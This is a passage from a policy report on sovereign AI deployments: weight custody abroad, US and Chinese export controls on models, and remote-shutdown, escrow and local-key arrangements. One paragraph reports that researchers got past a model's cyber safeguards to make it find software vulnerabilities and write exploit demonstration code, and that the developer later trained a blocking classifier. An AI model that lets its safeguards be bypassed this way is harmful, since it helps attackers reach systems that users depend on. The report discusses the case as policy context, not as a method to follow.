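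The delay shows how much the military relied on a company it had labelled a risk. Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. The department now wants several suppliers. Having several makes it less vulnerable if one withdraws, but also weakens termination as a remedy for the developers. If OpenAI ended its contract over a breach, the department could move the work to Google or xAI much faster than it replaced Claude.

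### What is known of Google's and xAI's terms

Google and SpaceX, Grok's developer, signed agreements for classified networks in May 2026. Anthropic did not, which DW attributed to the dispute over military use. Hegseth's January order applies to every AI contract, so both agreements presumably allow any lawful use. OpenAI had asked the department to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies, but that doesn't show whether Google or SpaceX received the same rights to run classifiers or keep cleared staff involved.

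Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reported that one of the companies, which it did not name, said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations. That sounds like OpenAI's weapons clause, but it could refer to another company's contract. GSA's proposed AI clause was still a draft in July, so it doesn't help with a comparison either.

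The documents The Intercept obtained on Google and xAI contain no section on system oversight. However, they come from the earlier prototype agreements, and as of September the government had not handed over either company's contract for classified networks.

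## Deployments abroad, export controls and national control

The Pentagon objected to depending on a company that might withhold its next model. A foreign government that licenses an American model also depends on the company that supplies it, and on the US government, which can order that company to stop. Many governments therefore ask for "sovereign" AI. Vendors use the word to mean several things, and a closed model can provide only some of them.

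### What governments mean by sovereign

| What the government wants | What it requires | Can a closed model provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data kept in the country | Local storage and local processing | Yes, if the developer lets the weights into the country |
| Local staff | Residents or cleared citizens run the machines | Often, but the developer still writes the software and its updates |
| Local law | No foreign court or ministry can give the supplier orders | Only if the developer is domestic too |
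| Freedom from being cut off | The model runs without anyone's permission | Possibly for an installed version, but not for later ones |

Data residency is the easiest form of national control to sell and to misunderstand. A supplier can store a ministry's records in the country and still send each prompt abroad for the model to process. If the processing must also be local, the developer has to take the risk of keeping a working copy of the model's weights in the country.

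It is harder for an American company to ensure that only local law applies to a customer's data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American companies must hand over data they control in response to a valid US order, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee French citizens' data would never be handed over under such an order. An air-gapped machine largely solves this problem, because the company has no access to the data. But the US government could still forbid the company to supply the next version of the model.

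### Who holds the weights in each country

The table covers the best-known deployments. Governments and developers have published almost none of the contracts, so most entries are based on one party's description or on a supplier's standard terms.

| Deployment | Do weights enter the country? | Who holds them | Who checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Singapore's agencies | Yes | Google's software, on site | Google | Google's announcement; full standard terms for the air-gapped product |
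| Google and KDDI, Japan | Yes | Google's software, in KDDI's data centre | Google | Companies' announcements |
| Google's air-gapped cloud run by a partner | Translation and speech models yes; Gemini not under the standard terms | Partner or customer | Google, through the customer's reports | Full standard terms |
| OpenAI with SAP, Germany | Probably | SAP's cloud subsidiary | Not public | Companies' announcements |
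| OpenAI's project in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Probably | OpenAI and Oracle, as operators | Not public | Companies' announcements |
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | Probably, in Microsoft's data centres | Microsoft | Microsoft, under an unpublished agreement | Microsoft's description |
| Mistral and the French armed forces | They start there | French state | Not public | Ministry's description |
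| Cohere's government customers | Yes, if installed on site | Customer | Customer, subject to Cohere's audits | Full standard terms |

### Gemini in Singapore and Japan

Google made Gemini available on customers' premises in August 2025. Shirodkar's announcement listed three Singaporean agencies among the customers. GovTech builds the government's digital services, HTX develops technology for the police and other home affairs services, and the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies works for the defence ministry. Google has not published their contracts.

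If the standard air-gapped terms apply, Google operates Gemini on the agency's site. This keeps the data local, and the staff can be local too if Google agrees to hire them, but the agency can't keep running the model by itself if Google leaves. With the connected product, Google could probably stop the model from abroad by withholding the heartbeat signal.

An agency should also check whether it is using a preview or a finished release. Google may suspend or discontinue a preview of an air-gapped feature at any time without notice, so a tax office that built its work around one could lose it before finding a replacement. Google also caps its liability for previews at $25,000 or less. For finished software, it can end maintenance with a year's notice, or sooner if the law or a serious security risk requires it. A year is enough time to move a translation service to another supplier.

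In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts chips destined for companies with American headquarters or an American parent, if they meet reporting requirements. The exemption favours arrangements that give the customer less control. A Singaporean agency that buys its own server for Gemini would presumably need a US licence, while Google may be able to bring in a server without one if it keeps and operates the machine itself.

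KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, differs from other customers because it plans to sell Gemini to other businesses from its data centre in Sakai, near Osaka. A Japanese manufacturer could use the model there without sending its data out of Japan or buying a server. The manufacturer would depend on KDDI for the building and power, and on Google for the model. KDDI can provide local staff and a contract under Japanese law, but it can't promise that the US government will always allow Google to supply the model.

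### When a local partner runs Google's cloud

Some customers want a local company to control the machines instead. In Luxembourg, Clarence, a joint venture between Proximus Luxembourg and LuxConnect, runs a disconnected Google cloud in local data centres. The German armed forces' IT company, BWI, chose Google's air-gapped product in 2025 for its own data centres.

A partner-operated deployment provides local data, local staff and an operator that answers to local courts. But Google's standard terms reserve the operation of Gemini to Google, so the customer does not get Gemini, probably the model it wanted most, unless it negotiates an exception. A ministry that has seen Gemini and partner operation advertised together should ask for both in the same contract.

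The partner can also end up with rights the ministry expected to have. Under Google's reseller terms, whoever creates a fine-tuned model has sole access to it, whether that is the partner or the partner's customer. If the partner fine-tunes a translation model on the ministry's documents, the partner could have the stronger claim to use that model. The ministry can avoid this by fine-tuning the model under its own account or by specifying who has the rights to it in its contract with the partner.

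### OpenAI in Germany and the UAE

In May 2025, OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build data centres and provide versions of ChatGPT suited to their languages and public services. The announcements describe the data as sovereign but include much less about the model weights.

OpenAI and SAP announced plans to launch a service for public employees in Germany in 2026. It would run on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's Azure technology in German data centres. If the model itself runs there, as the companies' emphasis on German data protection suggests, a German company has custody of the machines that run it. That company can keep foreigners out of the server room, but it relies on American companies for both the model and the underlying cloud software.

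The UAE project is much larger. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it. Users in the region could get faster answers, and the UAE would have some of the world's most valuable computing equipment on its territory. But two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, would operate the cluster, so the arrangement is closer to OpenAI running its own service abroad than to the government holding a copy of GPT.

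The UAE has one form of control over the project, because its authorities could cut the power or enter the site. That threat might deter a sudden American withdrawal, but it would also make OpenAI want to keep its most valuable weights encrypted and easy to erase.

### Microsoft's assurance agreement with G42

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The two companies signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a binding commitment to security and responsible use that they developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. The companies, not the governments, are the parties to it, and they have not published the text.

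Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters in May 2024 that the company's deal with G42 could eventually include a transfer of model weights, but he gave no date. One possible protection he described was a "vault within a vault", a separately secured area inside a data centre. If G42 broke its commitments, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. London is a sensible choice because neither side has to sue in the other's courts, but arbitration would not recover stolen weights.

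By November 2025 Smith was describing a safer arrangement, in which Microsoft used chips shipped under US licences to its own UAE data centres to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Customers get local processing while Microsoft keeps custody. The assurance agreement mainly addresses US concerns about the UAE, and public descriptions of it don't mention an American promise to keep the service running.

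### Mistral and Cohere as alternatives

For France, Mistral comes closest to meeting all four demands. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and software, on infrastructure under French control. The developer, the operator and the courts are all French. The US government can't directly order Mistral to withdraw a model the way it can order Anthropic to, though Mistral still needs American chips.

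A Mistral customer in another country gets less national control than a French one. If Morocco or Germany installed a closed Mistral model, it would swap possible American interference for possible French or European interference. It may prefer that, but it would still depend on a foreign supplier.

Cohere signed memorandums of understanding with the British government in June 2025 and the Canadian government in August 2025. These are plans to cooperate and don't set terms for protecting weights. Under Cohere's standard agreement, a government could run a model in its own building with no outside connection, and Cohere might be unable to switch it off even after revoking the licence. Private companies usually stop using a product when their licence is revoked, but a government under pressure might not. This is presumably one reason other developers avoid this arrangement for their best models.

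### The American rule on closed weights

Under American law, exports include sending a controlled file abroad and releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Sending an American item from one foreign country to another is a re-export.

The first US rule aimed specifically at weights was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the outgoing Biden administration published on January 15, 2025. It created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) put the threshold at 10^26 training operations. Exporting such weights to any user in any country would have required a licence, with exceptions for some recipients. The bureau reasoned that a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, unlike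 chips, which a smuggler has to move physically.

When it reviewed an application, the bureau would have considered the country, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient had agreed to. Companies based in 18 allied countries and territories could have qualified for an exception if they met certain conditions. Japan, Germany and France were among them, but Singapore and the UAE were not. If on-site Gemini had crossed the threshold, KDDI in Japan could have obtained it much more easily than Singapore's agencies.

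The bureau also explicitly excluded apps and programming interfaces from the controls. It wanted to control where the model files were while letting people in most of the world keep using the models. It exempted models with published weights too.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a May report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, described the rule as legally in effect but unenforced. The November 2026 chip rule rescinded the earlier rule, and according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that also removed classification 4E091.

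### What applies to weights now

Since November 19, 2026, US regulations have had no export classification specific to closed weights. A developer can probably export most of them to most destinations without a licence. It still can't send them to embargoed countries or to users it knows are prohibited, such as certain foreign military intelligence services. The Commerce Department can also tell a company by letter that a particular export needs a licence.

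Access over the internet has traditionally been outside these rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the bureau's long-held position that no export takes place when foreigners use software on an American server. The position applies only if the users can't download the software and don't receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. An on-site customer abroad receives the program and usually a key, so its supplier can't rely on that position. A German bank could therefore use a model hosted in Virginia without an export taking place, but sending the model to the bank's servers in Frankfurt would be an export.

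The November rule narrows the exception for remote use of chips. It requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 H200 GPUs. A ministry's eight-GPU Gemini server is far below that, but a national data centre selling spare capacity to Chinese companies could easily reach it and so put its own supply of chips at risk.

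### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted organisations working on cyber defence. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals anywhere in the world.

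News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter, reported that Anthropic needed an individual licence for any export, re-export or transfer, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for everyone, including Americans. It later explained that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

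The letter didn't give specific security concerns. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. These results make the order look disproportionate, though they come from the company the order hurt.

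On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick confirmed the change and credited two weeks of work with Anthropic. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and had offered the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

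This tested vendors' promises about sovereignty. A company that kept its data in a European cloud region, with European staff, would have lost Fable at the same time as everyone else. Anthropic also cut off customers who used the model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its other models kept working, so customers could fall back on an older Claude.

A copy installed on an air-gapped machine would have kept running, because neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department could have reached it. It is less clear whether the customer could lawfully have kept using it, since the order also covered transfers within a country. Letting an existing user ask another question might not count as a transfer, but copying the model to a second server probably would.

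Fable was a poor fit for many sovereign customers even before the order. Anthropic requires customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. A ministry that wants nobody outside to see its prompts would find this hard to accept, but Anthropic would lose an important protection if it waived the requirement.

### How strong the order's legal basis was

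Commerce relied on two powers. It can place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it can require a licence for an export that carries an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the order unprecedented because it covered every foreigner, whereas the second power concerns specific countries.

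The lawyers' other main objection was that Commerce treated using a model as receiving it. Mayer Brown pointed to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau took the opposite view of cloud software. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau didn't already have it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued that a foreigner doesn't receive the technology behind Fable just by using it, but that an Anthropic employee who works directly with the weights might.

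On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required consultation process, whether other public models had the same capability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada also sued to overturn the order.

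These objections are persuasive for hosted access, but they would be much weaker for a customer that wants the weights. Sending the weights to Singapore is an export in the ordinary sense, so the bureau can regulate it without a new legal theory. If a government moves from a hosted service to an on-site model, Washington may find it physically harder to cut off access but have a firmer legal basis for blocking the next delivery.

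### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The proposal makes a distinction similar to the one in the abandoned American rule. As AsiaOne (October 2026) reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese company could let a Brazilian bank send prompts to a restricted model in China, but would need approval to install it in São Paulo.

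The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

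A government worried about American orders therefore can't solve the problem by licensing a closed Chinese model. It would need Beijing's permission for the installation and probably for each restricted version after that. The draft's exemption for hosted access helps ordinary users, but not a ministry that won't send its data to China.

### Why the same switch protects one side and threatens the other

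Suppose officers overthrow an elected government a year after its defence ministry licensed a leading closed model. The junta would then control the machine that runs the model. It could use the model to track opponents or let a friendly foreign intelligence agency try to extract the weights. A lawsuit would do almost nothing to help, because the developer would have to enforce a judgment against a foreign state that may claim immunity. A remote shutdown would be the only remedy that works quickly, and most people would want the developer to use it.

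Suppose instead that there was no coup and the ministry has kept every promise, but the US government orders the developer to stop serving foreigners because of a flaw in the safeguards or a dispute over tariffs. Tax inspectors and border officers lose a system they use all day, and the ministry has no remedy because the developer is obeying its own country's law.

The machine can't distinguish these two cases because it checks whether a signal or a key has arrived, and in both cases neither has. Making the shutdown harder to use in the second case also makes it harder to use in the first, so the available compromises mostly change who decides and how long the decision takes.

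### Keys held in the customer's country

A ministry could keep the key manager in its own building. It would agree with the developer that only approved software may receive the key, and that nobody can withdraw approval from a version already installed. Ministry staff could then restart the model whenever they liked but could not read the weights by ordinary means. The developer would lose the ability to shut the model down but keep much of its protection against theft.

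This helps with a sudden order, but the protection weakens over time. The developer still has to approve each firmware patch, and if an export order bars it from doing so, the ministry must either leave a known vulnerability unpatched or lose the model. The ministry could buy spare servers in advance and have the developer approve them, which might cover a year or two of breakdowns.

The developer also has to accept that a national intelligence agency may have physical access to the machine for years, and published attacks have already extracted keys from such hardware. Developers can accept that risk more easily for a model that is a generation old, and few are likely to sell their newest model with permanent local keys.

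### Escrow

Companies that buy essential software often ask for escrow, in which an independent agent holds a copy and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops providing support. For a model, the agent would need the weights, the key, the program that serves the model, and instructions clear enough for people outside the supplier to run it. Google's published air-gapped terms don't offer this.

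Escrow protects the customer reasonably well if the developer goes bankrupt, because nobody is trying to prevent the release, but it works badly against an export order. An agent in the United States has to obey the order. If the agent is in the customer's country, the developer has to export the weights before there is any emergency, and local authorities could seize them. The United States also claims control over re-exports, such as sending an American item from Switzerland to Singapore, so even an agent in neutral Switzerland could ignore the order only if it were willing to risk its American business.

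### A local operator

If a local company runs the machines, a foreign government can't get the model turned off just by calling the operators. They work under local contracts and courts, so they could at least insist on a proper legal demand. For a ministry, the resulting delay may be the most useful part of the arrangement.

A local operator doesn't provide new versions of the model, and it is another company the developer has to protect the weights from. Encryption and remote checks can help keep the operator from reading the weights, but if those checks need a regular signal from the developer, the operator can't keep the model running for the customer when the developer stops sending it.

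### Promises between governments

Governments issue the orders, so an agreement between them could address the cause directly. The United States could promise to give 90 days' notice before restricting a model that an ally uses in public services, and to let installed versions keep running during that time unless somebody had stolen the weights or broken the agreed limits. In return, the ally could promise to guard the machines, admit inspectors and report any theft.

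The Fable order shows how easily such a promise could fail. A single department imposed the order with immediate effect and without consulting the others, so an assurance from the State Department might not have delayed it at all. A later administration could also abandon the promise, and a foreign ministry would struggle to find a court that could enforce it. A treaty would be stronger, but governments take years to negotiate treaties, and a model may be obsolete within a year.

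Notice is still worth asking for, including in the commercial contract, where a developer can at least promise not to exercise its own right to suspend without warning, except after a theft or serious misuse. Notice is far more useful to a government that keeps an open-weight model installed on its own hardware and practises switching to it. The open model will usually be weaker than the closed one, but the 2025 US rule exempted published weights, China's draft exempts technology that is already public, and no developer can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.
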